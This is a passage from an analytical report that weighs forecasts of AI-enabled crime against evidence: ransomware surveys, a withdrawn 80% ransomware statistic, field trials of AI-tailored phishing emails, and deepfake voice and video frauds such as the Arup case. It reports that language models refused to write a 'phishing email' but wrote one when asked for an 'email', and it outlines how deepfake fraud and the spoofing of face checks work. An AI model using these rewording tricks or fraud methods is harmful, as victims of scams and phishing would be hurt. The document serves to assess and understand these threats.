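"In some way" is also very broad. Alongside the 84%, Semperis reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack and that 44% of victims said attackers had exploited the victims' own AI agents or systems. It doesn't define any of these phrases where it presents the results. The two smaller figures add up to 84%, which may be a coincidence. If Semperis did add them, over half of the 84% concerns attacks on victims' AI, and Semperis may have double-counted any victim who reported both problems.

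*Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals whose organisations had all suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. They know a lot about the damage to their own networks, but they usually can't see how the attackers chose them or wrote the malware, so many of their answers about AI must be inferences. Because the sample includes only victims of successful attacks, the survey also can't show whether attacks that use AI succeed more often than others.

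Semperis has a commercial interest in the 2026 survey's results. *2025 ransomware study reveals relentless cyberattacks global organizations* (2025) described the company as "a provider of AI-powered identity security", meaning that it protects the systems that control who can log in to a network. The 2026 survey found that 87% of attacks compromised those systems. The finding may be correct, since attackers do want login details, but buyers have reason to treat it as marketing until a source with no product to sell confirms it.

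Other security companies have published similar surveys. Proofpoint (2026) surveyed 953 cybersecurity professionals in 12 countries, and 65% of the organisations affected by ransomware said AI had made the attack more effective. Proofpoint presented this as evidence that AI was making ransomware "significantly more successful", but a victim cannot compare the attack with the same attack without AI. Halcyon (2026) commissioned a survey of 100 American security leaders, of whom 6% believed AI had improved their defences.

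These surveys are reasonable evidence of what security staff believe, which affects budgets, but poor evidence of what attackers did. The FBI's 0.4% is no better as an estimate, because a company reporting locked files has little reason to mention AI, and the figures leave out cases that victims report to local FBI offices. Even together, the two sources barely narrow down the true share.

### The withdrawn figure of 80%

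An earlier claim about ransomware seemed better supported because it was based on a count of attacks rather than on opinions. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) reported that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

The paper labelled certain gangs as users of AI and counted every attack by those gangs, without looking for AI in individual attacks. Of 2,811 recorded attacks, it attributes 2,272 (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" gangs. The 2,272 is the sum of all the attacks listed for eight gangs, including 815 by LockBit and 548 by RansomHub. This method would count all 815 LockBit attacks as AI attacks even if the gang's only use of AI was one affiliate asking a chatbot to translate a sentence.

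The total of 2,811 is just as misleading. It equals the number of attacks in 2024 by the ten gangs in another of the paper's tables, which are the same eight plus Play (340 attacks) and Medusa (199). The 80% is therefore the eight gangs' share of attacks by these ten, not of all ransomware attacks. That table labels all ten gangs "AI-associated", so on that basis the figure could have been 100%.

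The evidence that the gangs used AI was thin. For Akira, with 314 attacks in 2024, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". The paper thus treats a forecast as evidence that the event had already happened, which is a particular danger for anyone using such data to check forecasts. It also calls WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks of self-spreading malware from 2017, examples of "AI-powered" attacks. Both spread through ordinary automation, which Buchanan and colleagues had distinguished from machine learning.

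The figure circulated for months before it drew much criticism. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told security professionals in September that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Then the security researcher Kevin Beaumont publicly dismissed the paper's findings as almost complete nonsense, and another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked its methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that MIT Sloan removed the paper from its website and announced a revised version.

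Beaumont based his objection on his experience responding to attacks. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he wrote that serious incident-response companies all say attackers get in through the same "classics", such as stolen login details and devices their owners had not updated. He concluded that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing".

He was right about the paper, but his evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. Knowing that an attacker used a stolen password doesn't show whether AI helped steal it or search the network afterwards. His observation is strong evidence against the claim that AI had transformed ransomware by 2024, because the attacks still began in familiar ways.

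### AI companies, criminal forums and incident responders

AI developers have the most direct evidence of misuse. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on customers they have caught misusing their models. They can read the conversations, so they can often establish that someone asked for help with a crime. They can't see what criminals do with another company's model or with one that runs on a private computer. Maras mentions Xanthorox, a system reportedly built for cybercrime and hosted on its developer's own servers, where no outside company could monitor it.

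The reports also cover only the misuse that a company detected and chose to disclose. A rise in the number of banned accounts may mean more crime or better detection. The company often knows what a user requested but not what happened next. If someone asks for a phishing email, the conversation won't show whether any victim paid.

Other researchers read the forums where criminals trade tools and advice. An advertisement for an AI hacking tool is evidence that somebody hopes to sell one, but not that the tool works or that a buyer ever committed a crime with it, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. Competent criminals may also keep useful methods to themselves, so forum posts could overstate AI's importance in some respects and understate it in others. Forums are still valuable for studying the skill barrier, because people who ask beginners' questions reveal how little they know.

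Organisations call in incident responders after an attack. Responders can examine the malware, the attacker's route through the network and sometimes the ransom negotiations, which makes them the best source on how break-ins unfold. But they see only the victims who noticed an attack and hired them, so their data is unlikely to include a pensioner who loses her savings to a scam that uses a cloned voice. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) summarises more than 800 incidents that S-RM, an incident response firm, handled in 2025. S-RM dealt with 67 ransomware groups that year, up from 58 the year before. The increase could mean that there were more groups, or that S-RM had more clients or different ones.

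Criminal cases can fill some of these gaps, because police who seize a suspect's devices may find both the AI conversations and the proceeds of the crime. But these cases are slow, and they mostly involve criminals who were careless enough to get caught.

| Source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Police complaints | Which crimes victims connect with AI, and how much those victims lost | The true share of crime that involves AI |
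| Security companies' surveys | What security staff believe about attacks | What the attackers did |
| AI companies' reports | That particular users sought help with a crime | Use of other models, and often whether the crime succeeded |
| Forum studies | What criminals discuss, sell and struggle with | How many crimes follow |
| Incident responders | How attackers broke in and what they did inside a network | AI use that left no trace there, or attacks on people who didn't hire them |
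| Criminal cases | How a particular offender used AI | How common such use is |

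## Personalised phishing at scale

The early forecasters broadly agreed that AI would let phishers tailor their messages without giving up scale. Brundage and colleagues based three predictions on this argument. They wrote that attackers "might" become able to carry out mass spear phishing, and so grow less choosy about their targets. They thought it possible that attackers would no longer need to speak their victims' language. They were most confident that finely targeted attacks would become more common, with spear phishing, for example, making up a growing share of all phishing.

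A year later, delegates at the UCL workshop put tailored phishing among their six most worrying AI crimes. They rated it high for profit and feasibility and thought it would be hard to stop, but rated its harm only slightly above average because phishers usually want money. AI could take details from victims' social media, imitate the style of a sender they trusted, and vary the messages to learn which ones got responses.

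### The economics of tailoring

A phisher's profit from a batch of messages is

profit = (messages sent × success rate × gain per victim) − costs

Suppose a criminal works for ten hours, values that time at $20 an hour and gains $200 from each victim. Tailoring a message by hand takes 30 minutes. Tailoring it with AI costs 3 cents, which is close to what recent trials have found. The success rates in the table are invented.

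| Method | Messages | Success rate | Victims | Takings | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | $2,000 | $200 | $1,800 |
| Tailored by hand | 20 | 1% | 0.2 | $40 | $200 | −$160 |
| Tailored by AI, as good as by hand | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | $200,000 | $3,200 | $196,800 |
| Tailored by AI, twice as good as generic | 100,000 | 0.02% | 20 | $4,000 | $3,200 | $800 |

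Tailoring messages by hand loses money here because the criminal reaches only 20 people, but it can still pay if the victims are rich. At $20,000 per victim, the same 20 messages would bring in $4,000 on average, so spear phishers have tended to pick their targets carefully. If AI tailors messages as well as a person does, the criminal earns about a hundred times as much as from generic phishing.

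But cheap tailoring pays only if it also raises the success rate enough. In this example, the AI success rate has to be more than 2.5 times the generic rate before the extra takings cover the extra $3,000. If AI only doubled the rate, the criminal would do better to stick with generic messages. The threshold is lower when generic phishing already works better. If one generic message in 1,000 succeeded, an improvement of just over 15% would be enough.

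Tailoring phishing messages to their targets had already become much cheaper by 2023. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Fred Heiding and others estimated that traditional phishing was still the cheapest, but that for an attacker with a language model, fully automated spear phishing cost only slightly more than generic phishing. The effect of tailoring on success rates is harder to establish, because researchers have to send messages to real people to measure it.

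### The Twitter experiment of 2016

Brundage and colleagues could cite one experiment in which a program had fully automated personalised phishing. *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* described a program that Seymour and Tully had built at the security company ZeroFox to send phishing messages on Twitter. It grouped users by their profiles and activity, and picked those who seemed easy to fool or especially valuable. It then found the topics each target posted about most and generated a short post on one of them, addressed to the target and containing a shortened link. It sent the post during the hour when the target was usually most active.

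In tests on 90 users, between 30% and 66% fell for the posts. Seymour and Tully did not explain why the range was so wide. They compared these rates with those other researchers had reported, which were 5–14% for mass phishing and 45% for large-scale manual spear phishing.

That comparison is weak, because they sent no generic posts to similar users. The program also selected people who were likely to respond, so some of its success may have come from the choice of targets rather than the wording. Twitter was also an easy setting, because posts were limited to 140 characters, readers were used to broken English, and shortened links were normal. Another researcher's earlier program had sent 41 machine-written emails to phishers to see whether they would click, and got two responses. The Twitter experiment was good evidence that automated tailoring could work in some settings, but it gave little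 reason to expect that it would soon work by email, where messages have to be longer and better written.

### Trials with language models

Language models let phishers write without broken English. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial. Its 101 participants, recruited mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, expected targeted marketing emails. A tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each person and wrote a profile, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the profile into an email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

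The share of recipients who clicked the link was 54% for fully automated emails, 54% for emails written by human experts, and 56% for AI-written emails that a person had checked and could edit. In the control group, which received adapted ordinary spam, 12% clicked. Researching and writing a comparable email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated version cost about four cents.

These results are uncertain because each group had only about 25 people. The 12% represents three people, and a 95% confidence interval around the AI result runs from roughly 35% to 71%. A bigger problem for the forecast is that the human experts sent their whole group the same email, inviting students from any discipline to apply for research posts, and it did as well as emails based on each person's own projects and colleagues. The trial therefore shows that a relevant, well-written email beats adapted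 spam, but not that tailoring it to the individual adds anything. Heiding and colleagues recognised that one message would not suit a larger and more varied group.

In 2025 Microsoft gave the same two figures, 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for ordinary phishing. Two independent trials would be unlikely to match on both, so Microsoft's figures should not count as a second result unless it describes a trial of its own. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports on the same 101 people, so it is not a new test either.

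In a much larger trial, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They searched the web for each email address and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. Most of these people received an email that AI had tailored to them, typically a conference invitation or an offer to collaborate. A researcher with phishing expertise tailored emails to another 100, spending five minutes on research and two on writing per email. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, a fake password reset written by a person or a survey invitation written by AI.

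| Email | Clicks among people with public information | Clicks among people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 10.4% of 3,177 | not sent |
| Tailored by a person | 24.2% of 99 | not sent |
| Generic, written by AI | 6.8% of 264 | 3.2% of 1,471 |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.9% of 283 | 4.0% of 1,635 |

(These percentages are shares of delivered emails. Czybik and colleagues' figure of 10.0% for AI tailoring is a share of emails sent.)

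Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring "almost triples" the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of them work, first calls the tailored emails "three times as effective" and later gives a factor of 2.4. All of these figures overstate the effect, because they compare people who have public information with a group in which most people have none and were less likely to click on generic emails. Among people with public information, 5.9% clicked on a generic email, and tailoring raised that rate by a factor of about 1.8.

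The difference is clear when the two generic emails are combined, but against the AI-written survey invitation alone it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p is about 0.06). Some of the difference may also come from the topics, since a conference invitation might attract more clicks than a password reset even without tailoring. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 field experiment in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent fake phishing emails to 7,225 students. On average 13.3% clicked, but the rate was 37.3% for a warning about course registration. Choosing a good topic can therefore matter more than the tailoring did at the German university.

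The German trial also contradicts an assumption behind the forecast, that more information about a victim makes a message more convincing. Among the third of people with the most public information, 6.3% clicked on a tailored email and 5.5% on a generic one, so tailoring made almost no difference. Czybik and colleagues found that models given more material paraphrased it more and strayed from the details that made a message personal. People with a large public presence may also be more wary.

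Human tailoring was more than twice as effective as AI tailoring. Czybik and colleagues note that people also did better than GPT-4 in an earlier test by Heiding's group with 112 participants, with click rates of up to 79% against up to 44%. However, the German trial probably understates what AI can do. The team used small models that run on a private computer, reasoning that a careful criminal would avoid leaving records with an AI company. In a small side test, ChatGPT wrote better profiles. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. A criminal using a leading model against people who had not been warned would probably do better, but the trial does not show by how much.

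In other studies, people judge messages. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails based on social media more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails. The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious they found it (rank correlation −0.49). This fits the forecast, but people read an email more carefully when asked to rate it than when clearing an inbox. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) also collects people's judgements and keeps them separate from evidence of what people do in the field.

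Together, the trials confirm the technical part of the forecast. AI can research thousands of people and write to each of them for a few cents, and the resulting emails work better than generic ones. The size of the improvement is uncertain, but the largest trial suggests it is fairly modest.

### Whether criminals do it

A criminal needs little skill to get a language model to write a phishing email. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when asked for an "email". Developers can't easily prevent this, because a good phishing email differs from an honest one mainly in the sender's intentions. About 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week by late 2025, very likely including some who write fraudulent emails for a living.

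It is much less clear that criminals have adopted mass spear phishing, in which AI researches each victim separately. A fluent email is not evidence of it, since a criminal can ask AI for one good generic message and send it to everyone. The Heiding team summarised its trial in *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked why scammers were not already fully exploiting the method. The reply was that it was "just a matter of time". That may be right, but this forecast has no deadline and was offered to explain why an earlier forecast had not visibly come true.

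The claim that spear phishing would make up a rising share of phishing is the easiest to measure, but it still hasn't been measured well. Czybik and colleagues cite 2023 figures from Barracuda Networks, which sells email security, showing that spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. The 0.1% figure is a useful baseline because language models had only just become widely available, but showing a rise would require the same count from a later year, using the same definition. That definition may be hard to keep, because AI can add a job title or a colleague's name to millions of messages, and analysts would have to decide how much tailoring makes a message spear phishing.

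Tailored attacks on thousands of people also predate generative AI. Brundage and colleagues mentioned Russian hackers who had sent expertly tailored messages to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department. The researchers assumed that this had taken a lot of labour, though they could not rule out automation. A government can afford that labour, so the forecast applies mainly to criminals with smaller budgets.

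### The language barrier

Seymour and Tully said in 2016 that their method worked across languages because it drew on whatever the target had posted. They didn't give results by language, but language models have since made the claim much more credible. In the German trial, the AI used each person's public information to try to work out whether they preferred English or the local language. A criminal could do the same without knowing either language.

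Brundage and colleagues were therefore right that the attacker's own language could stop mattering for the first email. It is less clear how many crimes this has made possible, because criminals could already get fluent text in other ways. The change probably matters most for languages with fewer speakers, where fewer criminals could write convincingly and clumsy grammar used to give many of them away. To show this, researchers would need phishing counts by language from before and after 2022, adjusted for the overall growth in phishing.

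### Whether losses have risen because of it

Reported phishing has grown, but much of the available evidence covers years before ChatGPT's release. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that complaints rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to about 300,000 in 2023. ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period. The FBI's later figures for phishing losses can't show how much AI contributed to the rise either.

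Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for a change at the moment ChatGPT appeared. They used an interrupted time series, a method that fits a trend to the data before an event and tests whether the level or slope changes afterwards:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after release + β₃ × time since release + error

Here Yₜ is the number of reports in week t, β₂ is the jump at the release on 30 November 2022, and β₃ is the change in slope. Reports to AbuseIPDB, a site where network administrators report malicious internet addresses, jumped by about 1.12 million a week, roughly a quarter above the trend. Reports of cryptocurrency scams to another site, Chainabuse, jumped by about 720 a week, roughly three quarters above the trend, and then grew faster than before.

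Luu and Samuel treat these results as an association, and they should not be read as more than that. The AbuseIPDB reports cover many kinds of activity besides phishing. Criminals would also need time to learn a new tool, so a gradual rise would be more natural than a sudden jump. The slope for malicious addresses fell slightly after the release, though not by a statistically significant amount. Anything else that changed around the same time could have produced the jump, including changes in who reported to these sites. The large cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for example, had collapsed earlier that month. Luu and Samuel's results held when they controlled for the price of Bitcoin, but the collapse might have affected scams, or people's willingness to report them, in other ways. A comparison series that AI should not have affected would have made the study much stronger.

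### Whether writing was ever the bottleneck

Tailoring phishing emails with AI should make the most difference against small firms and individuals, which fits the prediction that attackers would become less choosy about their targets. Phishing worked before AI, so a sceptic can argue that poor writing was not holding criminals back. That argument is stronger for large firms, because an attacker may need only one employee to click to get into the network. If each of 100 employees independently has a 4% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 98%. Raising each person's chance to 10% adds less than two percentage points. At a firm with ten employees, the same increase raises the attacker's chance from 34% to 65%.

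After the victim clicks, they still have to enter a password or open a file, the attacker has to get past any second login check, and someone has to move the money without a bank stopping it. A gang that steals 1,000 passwords a month but can launder money from only 50 accounts gains little by stealing 2,000, unless it uses the extra passwords to pick richer victims.

In Heiding and colleagues' economic model, profit depends heavily on these later steps. They found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to money, so they used the rates at which clicks lead to sales in ordinary online marketing, which have a median of 2.35%. They assumed that a successful attack earns $136 and that the tool costs $16,120 to build. At the median rate, a criminal in a low-wage country would have to email 10,213 people to break even. At the lowest rate they considered, 0.6%, the number was 54,123. Both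 figures assume that 54% of people click. If only 10% do, as in the German trial, the break-even number at the median rate rises to about 90,000. Criminals who rent a ready-made tool would avoid most of the building cost, so that cost is a bigger barrier to the first developer than to later users.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but this figure deserves little weight. They counted 15 minutes of labour for every generic email, although a mass mailer writes a message once and sends it thousands of times. On their assumptions, generic phishing loses money in every case they tried, which is hard to reconcile with how common it is. The journal version cites a simulation by Konradt and colleagues (2016) suggesting that phishing is generally unprofitable and attracts only people who like taking risks. If that is right, cheaper tailoring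 could draw in many new offenders. But people who already phish at a profit would see their profits grow by far less than 50 times.

The sceptic's case is weaker on delivery, where AI seems to help. Heiding and colleagues had to keep rewriting their spam email until mail programs stopped blocking it. Czybik and colleagues tested 3,949 of their emails against the university's commercial filter, which flagged one. Filters that look for known wording work less well when every message is different. They can still block suspicious senders, so Heiding and colleagues budgeted for a new web domain after every 100 emails.

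Defenders can use language models too. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten would be too unreliable for office use, yet it would have a 15% chance of letting all 18 through. The UCL delegates' view that tailored phishing would be hard to stop looks reasonable so far.

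### Direction, timing and size

The forecasters were right about how the technology would develop. Tailoring a phishing email now takes little effort, tailored emails work, and an attacker no longer needs to know the victim's language to write a convincing first email. Criminals very probably use AI to write more of their messages than they did in 2018. The more specific prediction, that spear phishing would make up a growing share of all phishing, is still plausible but unproven.

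Brundage and colleagues predicted the timing of the technology well, since ChatGPT appeared just within their five-year limit. In 2023 the researcher Julian Hazell used language models to write spear phishing emails to more than 600 British members of parliament for a few cents each, though he never sent them. Buchanan and colleagues expected machine learning to improve spear phishing in the near term, and they were also about right on when the technology would arrive. None of them said when criminals would adopt it, so that timing can't be scored.

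Nobody forecast the number of messages or victims, or the amount of money involved. Brundage and colleagues came closest when they wrote that AI would make the trade-off between scale and effectiveness "less acute". That careful wording fits the German trial well. Emails that AI tailored to more than 3,000 people got nearly twice the clicks of generic ones, but a person who spent seven minutes on each email still did more than twice as well as the AI.

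## Fraud with cloned voices and faked video

An employee who doubts an email can ask to hear the sender's voice or see their face. Voice cloning and faked video help fraudsters mainly by weakening that check.

### How the fakes work

A voice-cloning program learns from recordings of many speakers how voices differ in pitch, accent and rhythm. Given a sample of one person's speech, it reduces that voice to a set of numbers. The criminal types a sentence, and the program generates audio of it in a voice that matches those numbers. Other programs convert the criminal's own speech into the cloned voice.

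Live face replacement works on one video frame at a time. Software finds the criminal's face in the webcam picture and records its expression and angle. A neural network then draws the target's face with the same expression and angle, and the software passes the altered picture to the video-call program as if it came from an ordinary camera. This is harder than faking a recording in advance because the software has to do it about 25 times a second, with no chance to correct mistakes.

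The amount of data needed to clone a voice or face has fallen sharply. In 2019 the Canadian company Lyrebird asked users to upload at least a minute of speech, according to the NZ Herald. Bateman (2020) reported in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* that a leading seller needed five minutes for a convincing clone, and that programs working from three seconds gave very crude results. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which could imitate a speaker fairly well from three seconds of speech, less than the length of a voicemail greeting. Early face programs needed many video samples, which limited them mostly to celebrities, but by 2020 a single photo could be enough.

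Labour was a bigger obstacle than price, since some voice programs were already free in 2019. Bateman noted that a criminal making a deepfake phone call had to plan it carefully and type the replies during the call, while one phishing email could go to a whole company.

### What the forecasters expected

Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to use synthetic speech for impersonation and noted that companies were already selling the technology. They were more cautious about video, writing that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pass as another person in a video chat.

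A year later, the UCL delegates ranked audio and video impersonation first of their 18 crimes. They could already imagine convincing fakes that followed a fixed script, and they expected interactive ones later. In one of their examples, a fraudster video-calls elderly parents and poses as their child. The crime scored high on all four dimensions. Profit was the lowest of the four scores, partly because the delegates thought thieves would find individuals easier to fool than institutions.

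In the autumn of 2019, the market research company Forrester stated in its *Predictions 2020* that the costs of deepfake scams "will exceed $250 million in 2020". Almost none of the other forecasts gave both an amount and a deadline.

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation, in July 2020, Bateman judged the current financial threat from deepfakes to be low. The more than thirty specialists he had consulted disagreed sharply about whether it would grow. He expected skilled criminals with tailored schemes to adopt deepfakes, while many others kept using older, simpler methods.

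### The energy company fraud of 2019

Forrester cited a single crime to support its forecast. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) gives the fullest account. In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he sent €220,000 ($243,000). The fraudsters called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. The reimbursement had not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number, so he refused. The first payment had already moved on to Mexico and elsewhere. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the whole loss.

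Other accounts differ. Forrester described the defrauded company as German and attributed the fraud to "natural language generation", which is technology for producing text. The security company Nisos described the imitated executive as British. In the NZ Herald's version, the victim became suspicious and phoned his real boss, and the impostor rang while the two were talking. Both this version and the Journal's could be true.

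More seriously, nobody has shown that the fraudsters used AI. There was no recording of the call, and the insurer didn't know what software the fraudsters had used. Its fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, cloned his own voice with a commercial product and thought the result sounded real, but this shows only that the method was available. The victim recognised his boss's slight accent and the "melody" of his voice, but a talented human mimic might have imitated both.

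In 2019, Deeptrace found "no concrete evidence" that the voices in the reported company frauds were synthetic, according to its report as quoted in Biometric Update's *Harmful application of deepfakes ‘growing rapidly online,’ new report warns*. Deeptrace sold deepfake detection, so it had a commercial interest in accepting such stories. The security company Symantec knew of three similar cases, one with losses in the millions, but would not say whether the energy company was among them. Forrester was therefore extrapolating from a few cases at most, and the one it cited was unconfirmed.

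### Testing the $250 million forecast

If every fraud in 2020 had been as large as the one in 2019, reaching Forrester's figure would have required

$250,000,000 ÷ $243,000 ≈ 1,030 frauds,

or about 20 a week. A few very large thefts could have done the same, since eight frauds of $35 million would have been enough. There is another way to judge the figure. American businesses reported more than $1.7 billion in losses in 2019 from fraudulent payment requests, most of which needed nothing more than email. Forrester's $250 million equals about 15% of that sum. Its forecast was not limited to the United States, so the required share of all such fraud was smaller, but a barely documented method would still have had to become commonplace within a year.

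In one very large case, on 15 January 2020, a branch manager took a call from someone who sounded like the director of his parent company. The caller said the company was about to make an acquisition and a lawyer named Martin Zelner would coordinate it. Emails from the supposed director and lawyer confirmed the story, and the manager transferred $35 million. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* quotes the American court filing, which gave the number of defendants as at least 17. According to the filing, investigators in the United Arab Emirates found the fraudsters had used "deep voice" technology, but the quoted passage doesn't explain how they knew.

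The case became public only in October 2021, when Forbes found the filing in which the Emirates asked for American help tracing about $400,000. Early reports, such as Gizmodo's *Bank Robbers in the Middle East Reportedly ‘Cloned’ Someone’s Voice*, said the thieves had robbed a bank in the Emirates. Forbes corrected its article in May 2023. The victim was a Japanese company, and the manager worked at its Hong Kong branch.

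A fraud on the Chinese tax authorities involved a larger nominal sum. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes a group that had operated since 2018. The group bought high-definition photos of people on the black market and used an app to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. It then fed the videos to a government identity check through a phone with a hijacked camera. This let its shell company issue false tax invoices with a face value of 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), though the tax lost would have been only a fraction of that.

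| Case | Reported amount | Does it count towards Forrester's 2020 total? |
|---|---|---|
| British energy firm, March 2019 | $243,000 | No, it happened too early |
| Symantec's three cases, known by 2019 | Millions in one case | No, they happened too early |
| Chinese tax invoices, from 2018 | $76.2 million face value | No, this isn't a loss to business |
| Japanese company's Hong Kong branch, January 2020 | $35 million | Yes, if the voice was cloned |

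The documented total for 2020 is therefore about $35 million, or 14% of the forecast. Forrester's forecast was very probably wrong. When Forbes published the story, it knew of only one earlier voice-cloning heist, and the other $215 million has not come to light since. Still, the documented total isn't conclusive. Seven more cases as large as the largest known one would have made Forrester right, and nobody kept a worldwide count, companies often hide such losses, and that largest case came to light by luck.

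Forrester deserves credit for publicly grading its own predictions in *Reflections On 2020*. It gave this one a D, which on its scale means "Incorrect time frame; too early", rather than an F, which means the prediction didn't happen. The D is generous, because the year was part of the claim. Forrester also called the prediction its "moonshot" and admitted that it was hard to confirm, but the summary it had published beforehand said "will exceed" and didn't indicate that this was a long shot. If the forecast was wrong, its Brier score is 0.81 if "will" meant a 90% chance, but 0.04 if "moonshot" meant 20%.

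### Arup and other company frauds

The best-known case came four years later. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom and asked for a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious until he joined a video conference with what looked like the officer and other colleagues. He then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five bank accounts. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim, according to the South China Morning Post.

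The fake was less advanced than many people assumed. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, reports that police believed the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public clips of the officer. The faked officer never interacted with the employee. After giving the instructions, the fraudsters made an excuse to end the meeting and continued by text message. This was the fixed-script impersonation that the UCL delegates had thought possible in 2019, and it was simpler than the conversing chatbot that Brundage and colleagues had imagined.

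A second company lost nearly HK$4 million in May 2024 after a video call of almost 30 minutes. The police again believed the fraudster had played altered footage. Clifford Lo reported that a merchant buying cryptocurrency mining equipment lost HK$145 million in early 2025 after receiving faked WhatsApp voice messages that seemed to come from a supplier's financial manager. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* (2025) lists a deepfake fraud, also of HK$145 million, as the city's largest single fraud in the first nine months of that year.

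Hong Kong is a useful place to check claims of rapid growth, because its police have kept separate figures on deepfake fraud since 2023. A legislator had cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in early 2024, while the police had received three cases in 17 months. The two figures may not conflict, since such studies can include failed attempts that are never reported to the police. But a growth rate means little without a starting number. VSquare, an investigative journalism outlet, reports a 3,000% rise in attempts since 2023, which could mean an increase from one to 31 or from 10,000 to 310,000.

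Total fraud losses in Hong Kong fell from about HK$9.2 billion in 2024 to HK$8.1 billion in 2025, according to the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*. The Arup fraud alone made up about 2% of the 2024 total. Deepfakes have been used in some of the city's largest individual thefts, but they account for a small part of its fraud overall.

Surveys of companies suggest much larger losses than the FBI has recorded. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. A quarter of the victims had lost more than $1 million. The FBI recorded a little over $30 million in losses from AI-related business email fraud in 2025, according to SecureWorld. That total would cover only about thirty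 losses of $1 million nationwide. The FBI probably missed many cases, but the survey probably counted too many, because "suspected" incidents can include ordinary frauds that someone blamed on a deepfake.

### Relatives, celebrities and identity checks

In a family-emergency scam, the victim hears what sounds like a child or grandchild in tears, asking for money after an accident or an arrest. Fraudsters ran this scam long before voice cloning, since a frightened parent could mistake a stranger's sobbing for a son's. Bateman had already found unverified reports of scammers cloning relatives' voices in 2020. The FBI linked a little over $5 million in losses to cloned-voice versions of the scam in 2025, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles. Victims seldom learn whether the voice was cloned, so the true losses may be higher, but they would have to be far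 higher for this scam to rank among the costliest frauds.

A single deepfake in a fraudulent investment advert can reach a very large audience. Hong Kong police found or received reports of 21 deepfake clips of celebrities and officials between November 2023 and May 2024. By June they had received no report of anyone losing money as a direct result. Investment fraud made up most of the AI-related losses the FBI recorded for 2025. Older people bore $352 million of the AI-related total, according to AARP. Deepfaked endorsements probably caused some of the investment fraud losses, but nobody has counted that share separately.

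Criminals also use faked faces to pass automated identity checks. In August 2023, Hong Kong police arrested nine people over a scheme that involved HK$200,000 and used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans. In 2026, a court in Changsha, China, sentenced a student to a year and ten months in prison for using AI-made face videos and authentication codes to reset people's payment passwords, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo*. The UCL delegates had rated tricking face recognition as a separate and less serious threat because they expected it to lead to fairly small crimes. The loan and password frauds fit that expectation, but the Chinese tax fraud, which began before the workshop met, was much larger.

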